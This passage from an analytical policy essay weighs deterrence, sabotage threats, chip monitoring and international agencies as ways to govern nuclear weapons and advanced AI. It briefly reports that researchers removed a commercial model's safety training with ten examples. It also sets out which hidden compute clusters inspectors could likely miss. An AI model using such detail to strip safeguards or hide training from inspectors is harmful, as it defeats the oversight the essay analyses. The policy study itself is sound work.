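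Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, debated Waltz for years. He argued that the more states have the bomb, the more likely it is that an accident, a miscalculation or a badly run organisation will set one off. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Because risk accumulates, keeping the chance of a nuclear war below 5% over a thousand years would require a yearly chance below about 1 in 20,000. The 77 years since the Soviet test are far too short a period to show that the yearly chance is that low.

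*Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) calls the belief that one failure would end civilization misguided. Waltz's earlier essay argues that leaders who fear a larger exchange will want to draw back. They may well do so, but no two nuclear powers have ever had to stop a nuclear war that had already begun. The nearest test is the war India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. It stayed small and conventional, which supports Waltz on escalation, but the fact that it happened counts against his claim that nuclear states "do not want to fight at all".

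Waltz's argument holds only if some weapons can survive a first strike and reach their targets, and he himself made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. It also requires an attacker who can be identified and has something to lose. That describes governments fairly well, but not a terrorist with a stolen bomb, a careless laboratory or one of Bostrom's attackers who do not mind dying.

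Craig replies that retaliation makes war less likely each year without removing the danger, which is persuasive if the yearly chance of war never falls below some level above zero. Among supporters of agencies, Sagan, quoted in CISAC's *The Great Debate*, says the Cold War balance is no longer possible. He says the choice is between abolition and a world with many more nuclear states, where terrorists would have more chances to steal or buy a bomb. Perkovich and Acton (2010), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reject both Waltz and Craig. They think states could abolish nuclear weapons by reordering their relations with one another, and that world government "need not be invoked".

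### Deterrence between AI powers

Superintelligence could undo the conditions Waltz relied on. A country that had it might find every hidden submarine or build a missile defence that worked, and could then attack without fearing retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask what that country's rivals would do before that happened. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI.

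"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states would prepare to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to building superintelligence, because no government could rely on another's promise to use it peacefully. A government that expects sabotage has a reason not to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that states should make it deliberate and predictable. It doubts that a moratorium would work without enforcement, and argues that a crash programme to win the race would provoke sabotage.

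The threat is plausible because AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want governments to agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with mild interference, and to talk regularly about what would trigger stronger ones. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement. They think this is the most likely way for one country to leap ahead, or for everyone to lose control.

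A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while a state using MAIM threatens to stop a rival's project before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues see this as a weakness. They reason that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on.

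The earlier formula shows how much this matters. In it, G is the gain from reaching superintelligence first, L is how much more a state loses if it is sabotaged than if it holds back, and p is the chance that sabotage works.

| Case | G | L | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack for a modest prize | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| AI project; sabotage wastes only the money spent | 100 | 1 | 99% |
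| AI project; sabotage also wrecks the state's other AI | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| AI project; sabotage comes with heavy further penalties | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and others could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja would also aim the threats at the riskiest methods, so a state could keep its ordinary AI industry by avoiding those methods. That gives the state more to lose and moves it down the table. This helps, but in the last two rows sabotage still has to succeed far more reliably than nuclear retaliation has to.

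Other critics think the saboteurs might act too late or too soon. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement against superintelligence, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart and doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead. If neither could, an attack would be a needless act of war. A foreign intelligence service would also struggle to tell when humans had stopped being involved, because AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research and satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing.

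*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours some deterrence because it would slow both sides. But it argues that the arrangement could break down if developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, because rivals would then have no mild first step and could only threaten a missile strike. The essay predicts that deterrence would delay the most advanced AI but not halt it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a similar limit, since they hope to gain some years in which states can build something more stable.

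Their September 2025 essay cites American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of pre-emption. The later record is discouraging, since inspectors lost track of Iran's most dangerous uranium and the attackers went to war again five months after the essay appeared. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do.

MAIM therefore assumes that superintelligence needs large, fragile and visible facilities, that a decisive lead takes long enough to build for others to notice, and that sabotage will not escalate into war. Advocates of a world-level institution would say this leaves the great powers in Bostrom's Type-2a trap, where each is afraid to wait. Supporters of agencies can claim much of the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues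 already includes the threat of force against anyone who builds superintelligence. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a common body with inspectors or each rival, using its own spies, decides that a state has crossed the line.

### A society of states without a government

W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz, a political philosopher, rejects a world state without relying on fear. He thinks states can form a society with no ruler above them, as the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius described in 1625. They accept rules and keep most of them because they share interests and expect other states to do the same. In his view, supporters of a world state overlook this possibility and see only lawless struggle or a single authority. Immanuel Kant's league of free republics is a later version of Grotius's idea, and Korab-Karpowicz sees the United Nations as its imperfect modern form.

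Korab-Karpowicz also attacks the comparison between states and Hobbes's individuals. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in 1949 that people obey the law mainly because it fits their community's idea of justice, and only partly because they fear the police. When the American colonies formed a federation, a common language and a recent war of independence held them together. Humanity has no such community, so Korab-Karpowicz expects a world state to face constant rebellion. Among his evidence is a count Hans Morgenthau used in the 1940s, in which 28% of the 278 wars between 1480 and 1941 were civil wars. Morgenthau later decided that nuclear weapons made a world state necessary.

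The count does show that having a government does not guarantee peace. But about 200 of the wars were not civil wars, and the count cannot be used to work out how many of those a world government would have prevented or turned into rebellions. The argument about community is stronger, though mainly against a full world state. People would need to agree on much less to accept a common authority over plutonium than to accept one over everything an army might be used for.

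Korab-Karpowicz would strengthen the UN through diplomacy and persuade the great powers to stop acting without its approval. The United States acted without it in Iraq in 2003, and Russia did in Crimea in 2014. He does not explain what would make the great powers stop, and the world-state theorists would say that nothing can. His remedy also assumes that the world can recover from violations. International law survived Iraq and Crimea, but it might not survive a violation that gave one state a permanent military advantage. Defenders of agencies can accept most of his argument, because an agency is the kind of institution a society of states creates. They would add that inspectors help states trust one another.

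### Leaving control to national governments

The United States prefers to control AI at home. It has relied heavily on voluntary commitments since 2023, when seven companies promised the White House that independent experts would test their models before release. It can also compel companies, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Council on Foreign Relations).

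A national government already has courts, police and intelligence services, and its orders to a company take effect in days. For AI, two governments might be nearly enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. If both supervised their own companies strictly, they would cover about 90% of that computing power without any other state having to give up anything.

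But each might supervise its companies strictly and still race the other. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic argued that slowing AI development would probably be good if rivals verifiably did the same. Goldstein's article on the report lists five barriers to this. Arms control agreements took decades to build, and there is much less time. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever carries on during a pause could take the lead. Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world. Somebody would have to monitor chip production. Finally, China is unlikely to agree, a problem the report did not mention.

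These barriers make an agreement hard to reach without making national control safe, and Goldstein himself still favours a collective effort. Some of the barriers also obstruct the alternatives. If training runs are easy to hide, that undermines MAIM as well as the treaties, because a government cannot sabotage a project it has not found.

Gomes replies with the case for an agency. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it without its maker's permission, so no single country can take it back. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in January 2025, despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. Researchers have removed the safety training from a commercial model using ten examples, for less than $0.20. Restrictions also lead buyers to hide their purchases. In 2025 American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced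 chips. Gomes wants safeguards in the chips themselves and an international body with a role like the IAEA's. He acknowledges that this would do little about chips already in use.

National control relies on the most dangerous AI staying expensive and concentrated in a few countries, and on each government being able to contain whatever its own companies build. Bostrom would reply that a single government that refuses to police its territory can undo the efforts of all the others. That is a strong objection for a cheap and lethal technology, but a weaker one for models that only two countries can afford to train.

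### Strengthening society's defences

Other critics of tight control expect it to fail and want to prepare for that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that limiting what people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. It argues that societies should also reduce the harm a capability does once many people have it, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. A hospital threatened by AI-assisted hackers, for example, might keep its most important machines off the internet, patch the rest, and practise restoring its records from backups.

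Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience of this kind the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so preventing their spread cannot be the main protection. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations set, which would leave time to adapt. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They base their view of the pace partly on a trial in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That is some evidence against imminent recursive self-improvement, but they plan to repeat the trial regularly because the models keep improving.

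Some of the measures are already familiar. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures against disease, and proposes to help defend important organisations that cannot afford good cybersecurity. Such measures have major advantages over treaties. A country can adopt them alone, they threaten nobody, and they also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals.

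How much resilience measures would help depends on the threat. If each person infected with a new disease would infect three others, masks, clean air and vaccines that together block 70% of infections bring this down to 0.9, and the epidemic dies out. If each person would infect ten others, the same measures bring this down only to three, and the epidemic keeps growing until they block more than 90%. Resilience works best where defence is cheap and there is time to improve it after the first attack. If Robin Hanson is right to doubt that lone attackers are becoming more dangerous, the case for relying on resilience is stronger.

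Such defences fail by definition against Bostrom's black balls, and air filters would not restrain two governments that each feared the other would strike first. Scher and colleagues would make the same objection about superintelligence, which they want to forbid because they see no reliable way to defend against it once it exists. Supporters of more modest agencies have less reason to object. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents its measures as a complement to limits on development, and Kapoor and colleagues want a broad portfolio of defences, so a government could follow their advice and still join an agency. Resilience can replace international control only if people can still defend against AI after it has spread.

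## Can an agency catch and stop a violator?

Supporters of agencies and supporters of a world state disagree most sharply about what would happen when a government broke the rules. Iran shows that finding a violation and ending it are separate jobs. Inspectors established most of the facts about its uranium, but two wars still followed.

### Uranium, chips, models and ideas

Some critics doubt that an AI agency could even find violations. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the British institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that a nuclear bomb requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software and has uses throughout the economy, so they think it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain". They would prefer an international panel that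 assesses evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, calls verification "practically impossible" because advanced projects are secret and the technology spreads quickly to huge numbers of users, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

The usual reply is that software needs hardware. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Brundage thinks this supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because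 there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers.

| | Scarce? | Visible to inspectors? | Easy to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb material | Yes; few countries can make it | Yes; it leaves measurable traces | No; someone has to produce every kilogram |
| AI chips | Yes; a few companies control production | In large data centres, yes; in small clusters, often not | No; copying one takes an advanced factory |
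| Trained models | Only while their owner keeps them secret | No; a model is a computer file | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Research ideas | Only until someone publishes or leaks them | Only through the people who work on them | Yes; people carry them in their heads |

Afina and Lewis are right about models and ideas, but their critics are right about chips. An agency could therefore hope to control the training of powerful new models as long as training takes many chips. It could do very little about models people have already downloaded. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and people can run compressed versions of many of them on ordinary computers.

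Chips are also harder to monitor than uranium in one respect. A data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading a different program, whereas a state that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb has to alter it physically, which takes weeks or months. Inspectors therefore have to check what the chips are being used for as well as count them.

### How small a cluster could inspectors find?

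Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if dangerous models came to need less computing power, the first part of chip control to fail would be finding undeclared chips that people already have. They expect inspectors to remain fairly good at following new chips from the factory and watching chips in declared data centres, however few chips a violation takes.

An agency would have a lot of chips to find. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Using public sources and looking only for large sites, it had located data centres that held 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but might leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

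Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft treaties use as their unit. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, whereas smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

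A cluster too small to find may still be large enough to break the treaty. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform about 10^19. They would need 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, to reach the limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues. Other proposals would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

| Cluster | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
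|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Probably not | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 H100s | With difficulty | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Very probably | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A limit of 10^27 operations would be far easier to police, since breaking it within a year would require a very large site. But it would allow models trained with 50 times as much computing power as GPT-4. A limit of 10^24 is safer if everyone obeys it, but inspectors could not be confident of catching a state that broke it. For example, American prosecutors broke up a smuggling network in 2025 whose $160 million would have bought about 5,000 H100s at that year's price, enough to reach 10^24 operations in a little over two days.

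Nuclear negotiators had to make a similar choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests. An AI treaty on the same principle would set its limit at a level where inspectors can detect violations, and accept that some dangerous work might continue below it.

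Besides using satellites, an agency could find a hidden project through its electricity use, its spending or skilled staff who talk. Suppose an agency has four independent ways of finding it, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. That would worry most governments thinking of cheating. It would not have satisfied the American commanders who rejected a "99% guarantee" in 1946, though Panda (2026) warns against this kind of worst-case thinking in *Trust, but P(verify)*. Whether 76% is good enough depends on how much a state could gain from one undetected violation.

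### Inside the data centre

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must work out what the chips are being used for, preferably without learning the owner's secrets. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that engineers are developing devices for this. The devices are not ready yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to check that the centres stayed shut. Better devices would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so countries would give up much less by joining a treaty.

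Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving inspectors much more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, with much the same access as employees, and check whether the company is keeping its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks, and has committed Anthropic to accepting them. He hopes that governments, including authoritarian ones, might eventually coordinate too.

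In an early example of such access, the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it. This was a friendly inspection of a willing company. In an international agency, some inspectors would come from rival countries, and governments would have to decide whether to impose sanctions based on evidence they might not be allowed to see.

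Brundage calls a related difficulty the "last mile" problem. Inspectors in Iran could measure enriched uranium, but they could not determine whether the government had decided to build a bomb, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed on this. Similarly, an AI agency might easily track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off an important safety feature because the feature was slowing its research. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help, but doesn't claim to know which risks they would work for.

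### A limit that loosens by itself

Even perfect inspection would not stop better algorithms from eroding a fixed limit on training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability, C, and fitted the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much extra computing power helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by some amount Δb, a developer can reach the same C with a smaller F, and the saving is a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues found that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by about 0.297 a year. The saving is therefore e^1.77, or roughly sixfold a year.

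After three years, the computation needed to reach a given capability would have fallen by a factor of 216 (6 × 6 × 6). A model trained with the permitted 10^24 operations would then be as capable as one that used to take about 2 × 10^26, which is ten times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The unchanged limit would no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent.

| Yearly saving | What 10^24 operations would match after three years | Limit needed to stand still |
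|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 50 times | 1.3 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^18 |

The table covers a wide range because the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure k properly in only three families of models, all made by Meta, and the results were consistent with anything from no saving to a fiftyfold saving each year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older estimate of a threefold saving. The saving might also be smaller for small training runs than for large ones, but Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. All these estimates describe a period when researchers could run any experiment they could afford, and a treaty that banned large experiments would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms.

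Other developments could make violators harder to catch and stop. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Scher and Thiergart had warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that AI might take over research on algorithms relatively early. They add that the computing power chips provide per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

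An agency could keep lowering the limit, but if the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the limit would have to drop to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP within three years. Anyone could then break it with the sixteen H100s they were allowed to keep without supervision, and the agency would have to look for clusters far smaller than any it could realistically find.

Limits could apply to what a model can do instead of how much computing goes into it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Better algorithms also reduce the loss, so a limit on loss would not loosen as algorithms improve, the way a limit on computing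 would. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and thinks a complete system would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. A limit on loss would also not help inspectors find a hidden cluster, because they can only measure the loss of a model they know about.

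### What it costs to restrict research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty has to slow the research itself, though they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which was nearly two years' progress at the rate they assume. Another such discovery could make the treaty's limits obsolete with little warning. Someone might also find a different way of building AI that needs few chips, or no specialized ones. They think that if research continued freely, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring everyone's computer would be wrong even if it were possible.

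Research restrictions would have drawbacks that limits on data centres do not. They would affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, and a government that wanted to watch its critics could misuse the power to track researchers. Society would also lose useful discoveries, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also make a general model cheaper to train.

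The restrictions might also hinder safety research. Amodei argues that a slowdown is worthwhile now, though it would not have been in 2023, because researchers can learn a great deal about how AI goes wrong by experimenting on current models. A treaty would have to allow those experiments while forbidding similar ones that make models more capable.

The restrictions also might not hold. Hatz describes work by Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extraordinary security. Ord expects the important ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate. A ban could still slow research by scattering researchers and depriving them of computers, but it could not erase what they already know.

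The spread of automated research could make policing somewhat easier, because human researchers can have ideas anywhere, while AI agents need chips, and large numbers of them need a data centre that inspectors could visit. But inspectors would have to distinguish agents inventing better algorithms from agents doing ordinary programming, and nobody has yet shown that they could do this reliably.

### When a small state is caught

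Suppose a small country with no nuclear weapons has secretly assembled 20,000 H100s. A former employee tells the agency, satellite pictures support the story, and the government refuses to let inspectors in. The agency's council finds the country in violation. Other member countries stop selling it chips, and the UN Security Council imposes sanctions. The country cannot make its own chips and depends on foreign trade, so its government probably gives in. If it doesn't, stronger countries could destroy the site at little risk to themselves.

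One risk is that enforcement comes too late. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran four years after the world learned of its secret sites, and negotiating the deal that limited its programme took nine more years. The cluster in this example would need about 14 hours to perform 10^24 operations. Developing something really dangerous would take many experiments and much more time, but perhaps not thirteen years. The agency's members would therefore need to agree beforehand that refusing to admit inspectors is itself a violation, and on how they will respond to it.

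The other is that the small state may have a powerful friend. Wasil's example is Syria and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects states under the treaty that bans such weapons. The organisation has stronger formal powers than the IAEA, since any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it found that Syria had broken the treaty, and it suspended some of Syria's rights. Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council took no stronger action.

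### When a permanent member is caught

In 2024, the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the organisation's governing council and faced American sanctions. Wasil reports that there had been no official investigation by November of that year. Individual countries could punish Russia, but no institution could force it to stop.

An AI agency would face the same problem if inspectors found a forbidden training run in the United States or China. That country could veto any Security Council action, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also let it block the agency's own ruling. The founders could abolish both vetoes, but other countries would still have to decide whether to confront a nuclear power.

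A violator is stopped only if the agency finds the violation, other states agree to act, and their action works in time. The numbers below are invented to show how much the same agency's performance could vary.

| Violator | Agency finds it | Others act | Action works in time | Chance of being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state without a protector | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Permanent member | 80% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

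Perfect inspectors would raise the small state's chance of being stopped to 64%, but the permanent member's only to 6%. With a 5% chance of being stopped, the harm from being stopped would have to be about twenty times the benefit of success to deter anyone. An agency that wants to restrain great powers should therefore put most of its effort into what happens after a violation.

Brundage draws a similar lesson from Iran. He supports an "IAEA for AI" with good access and a reputation for neutrality, but points out that such an agency would not tell anyone what to do about a country that refused to comply. He expects it to work best where governments already want the same thing. Hardly any governments want AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so they might accept common minimum standards and welcome proof that others were meeting them. The agency would help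 much less if a government believed it would be safer breaking the rules.

### Would superior force close the gap?

Craig proposes a world state that holds all the weapons, so that no member could resist enforcement or keep the world state's police out of a suspected site. But the great powers would first have to hand over their weapons, and until they did, the new government could no more overpower them than an agency could. Craig's argument therefore explains how an established world state would deal with a violator, but not how to compel a great power that refuses to join.

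A nuclear power can sometimes be compelled without war. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for a halt. Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, stopped within days, largely because the United States refused to support its currency. In 1962 the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after an American blockade, although it also got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw missiles from Turkey. These cases are not very reassuring for AI, because Britain depended on the country pressing it and the Cuban crisis nearly led to nuclear war. Heavy sanctions after its 2022 invasion did not make Russia leave Ukraine. A government that thought superintelligence would let it dominate the world would have even more reason to hold out.

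Force would also have to be in the right place. If the governor of a province in a world state seized data centres containing a million H100s, the chips could in principle perform 2 × 10^26 operations in under three days, although a real training run would be slower. An overwhelming army on another continent might arrive too late. The world state would need guards at the data centres or a way to turn the chips off remotely, and separate states could try to set up either by treaty.

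Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this kind of control. They would put every chip in a monitored facility, where an operator could cut off the power to all of them at once. They consider this reliable as a last resort, but they don't analyze how the United States and China would check on each other or what would follow a violation. If a host government's soldiers expelled the inspectors, that government would control the power switch. Locks built into the chips would be harder to overcome, but every country would have to trust that the locks on its own chips were not a rival's weapon.

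Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic alternative, which is to dismantle the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, so other states would have plenty of time to respond, with or without a world government. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also take away the AI that people already use safely.

### Penalties short of war

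States could agree on sanctions that take effect automatically. The Iran nuclear deal included such sanctions, and no veto could block them, but Russia and China refused to recognise the ones it restored in 2025. Even when sanctions need no vote, each government still has to stop its own companies from trading with the violator. Many would hesitate to cut off trade with the United States or China, on which their economies depend.

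Control of the chip supply would be easier to carry out, since so few companies are involved. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade to bring China into an agreement to slow AI down, but he adds that China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. The threat may well be useful in negotiations. But restricting trade as a penalty for breaking an agreement is too slow to stop a country that already has a million chips, though it would leave that country further behind each year. Like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, it would also do little to restrain the United States.

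The great powers could also inspect each other, and if one broke the agreement, the penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases, and no higher authority enforced the treaty. The arrangement lasted for decades under START and its successor, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Shih, Song and colleagues, who include both Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could similarly let China and the United States cooperate on more of AI's risks.

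Mutual inspection is enough only if a violator gains little before the other side catches up. Suppose one country starts forbidden research and the other notices after 20 days and does the same. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result sixfold each year, a 20-day lead would cut it by about 10%, which is a small advantage. If AI sped up research so much that a year's progress took a month, the same lead would cut it by a factor of more than three, and the leader might use its advantage to pull further ahead. Brundage says some crucial steps in AI might take only hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous work might take months, and that nobody knows yet.

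Wasil thinks it unrealistic to expect any agreement to last forever. He would judge an AI agency by how much time it gives researchers to learn to build advanced AI safely, which might be 10, 30 or 50 years. By that standard, an agency could be worth having even if a great power would eventually defy it. Craig would reply that a permanent danger needs a permanent solution. He has a point about nuclear weapons, since no amount of research will make them harmless.

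### What would settle the question

Governments could test detection without a treaty. One team could install chips at sites of different sizes, and another could try to find them using only methods a treaty would allow. If the searchers regularly found clusters of 1,000 H100s, a limit of around 10^25 operations would be fairly safe to rely on for now. If they missed clusters of 10,000, even that limit would depend mostly on trust. Better measurements of how quickly small training runs become more efficient would show how long any limit could last, and whether a treaty would need to restrict research.

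Enforcement is harder to test, and most of the dispute depends on how long a violator would need to gain a decisive lead. Evaluators inside the leading companies could help estimate this by measuring how much AI speeds up research. If it would take a year or more, rivals would have time to inspect, protest, impose sanctions and resume their own work, and an agency might be enough. If it would take a few days, trade and diplomatic penalties would come too late. Somebody would need physical control of the chips beforehand, and a great power would have to let others have that control on its own territory. If a great power accepted a binding ruling against itself on a smaller matter, such as the closure of a single data centre, that would be the first real evidence that this is possible.

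## Would a world-level institution be worse than the danger it controls?

An institution that could shut down an American or Chinese data centre against the host government's will would be strong enough to do many other things. Critics fear that it would become a tyranny, that rivals would fight to control it, or that nobody could ever remove it. Some of these objections apply only to a full world state, but others apply even to an international laboratory.

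### Kant's despotism

Immanuel Kant feared that a world government would be both oppressive and too weak to keep order. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that "a soulless despotism" would end in anarchy. If he was right, people would give up their freedom without getting lasting security in return.

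Kant warned against a universal monarchy, in which one power has overruled all the others. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals had done, and form a state of nations that would eventually include everyone. He expected governments to reject "in practice what is correct in theory", so he settled for an alliance against war. His warning is therefore a strong argument against uniting the world by conquest, but a much weaker one against a republic that states join by consent.

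His claim about size is also much less plausible now. India has more people than the whole world had in 1795, and it has held competitive elections for most of the time since independence.

### Civil war over the centre

Kenneth Waltz, who trusted nuclear deterrence to keep the peace, thought countries would start preparing for a "world civil war" if a world government seemed likely (quoted in Koenig-Archibugi 2024, *The Universal Republic*). The more a central government can do, the more each group stands to lose if a rival controls it. A country that loses a vote at the United Nations still has its army and territory, but in a world state that held all the weapons, the losers would have to trust the winners.

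Pierre Dubois, whom Koenig-Archibugi cites, made this objection around 1306. He predicted that a single ruler of the world would bring "wars, rebellions, and dissensions without end". Dubois instead proposed an international organization to settle disputes between European rulers, perhaps the earliest plan of its kind.

During the Cold War, each side expected the other to take control of any world government. Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, says Waltz was thinking of the Soviet Union taking over a world state to impose communism. A Soviet writer, E. A. Korovin, feared that a world parliament would let a hostile majority "dictate their will to the rest of mankind". Yunker, an economist who supports a limited world government, thinks the collapse of Soviet communism removed most of this problem. But a government can fear being outvoted by its rivals even if none of them wants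 to export an ideology, and relations between the great powers have become much worse since he wrote.

The kind of civil war would depend on who held the weapons. If countries kept their armies, as Wendt would allow, a civil war would look much like a war between states today. If the central authority held every nuclear weapon, as Craig wants, a faction that seized them could use them without fearing retaliation.

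### Lost diversity

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, objects to world government even if it is not tyrannical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that such a strong and pervasive government could wipe out distinct cultures and communities that are valuable in themselves.

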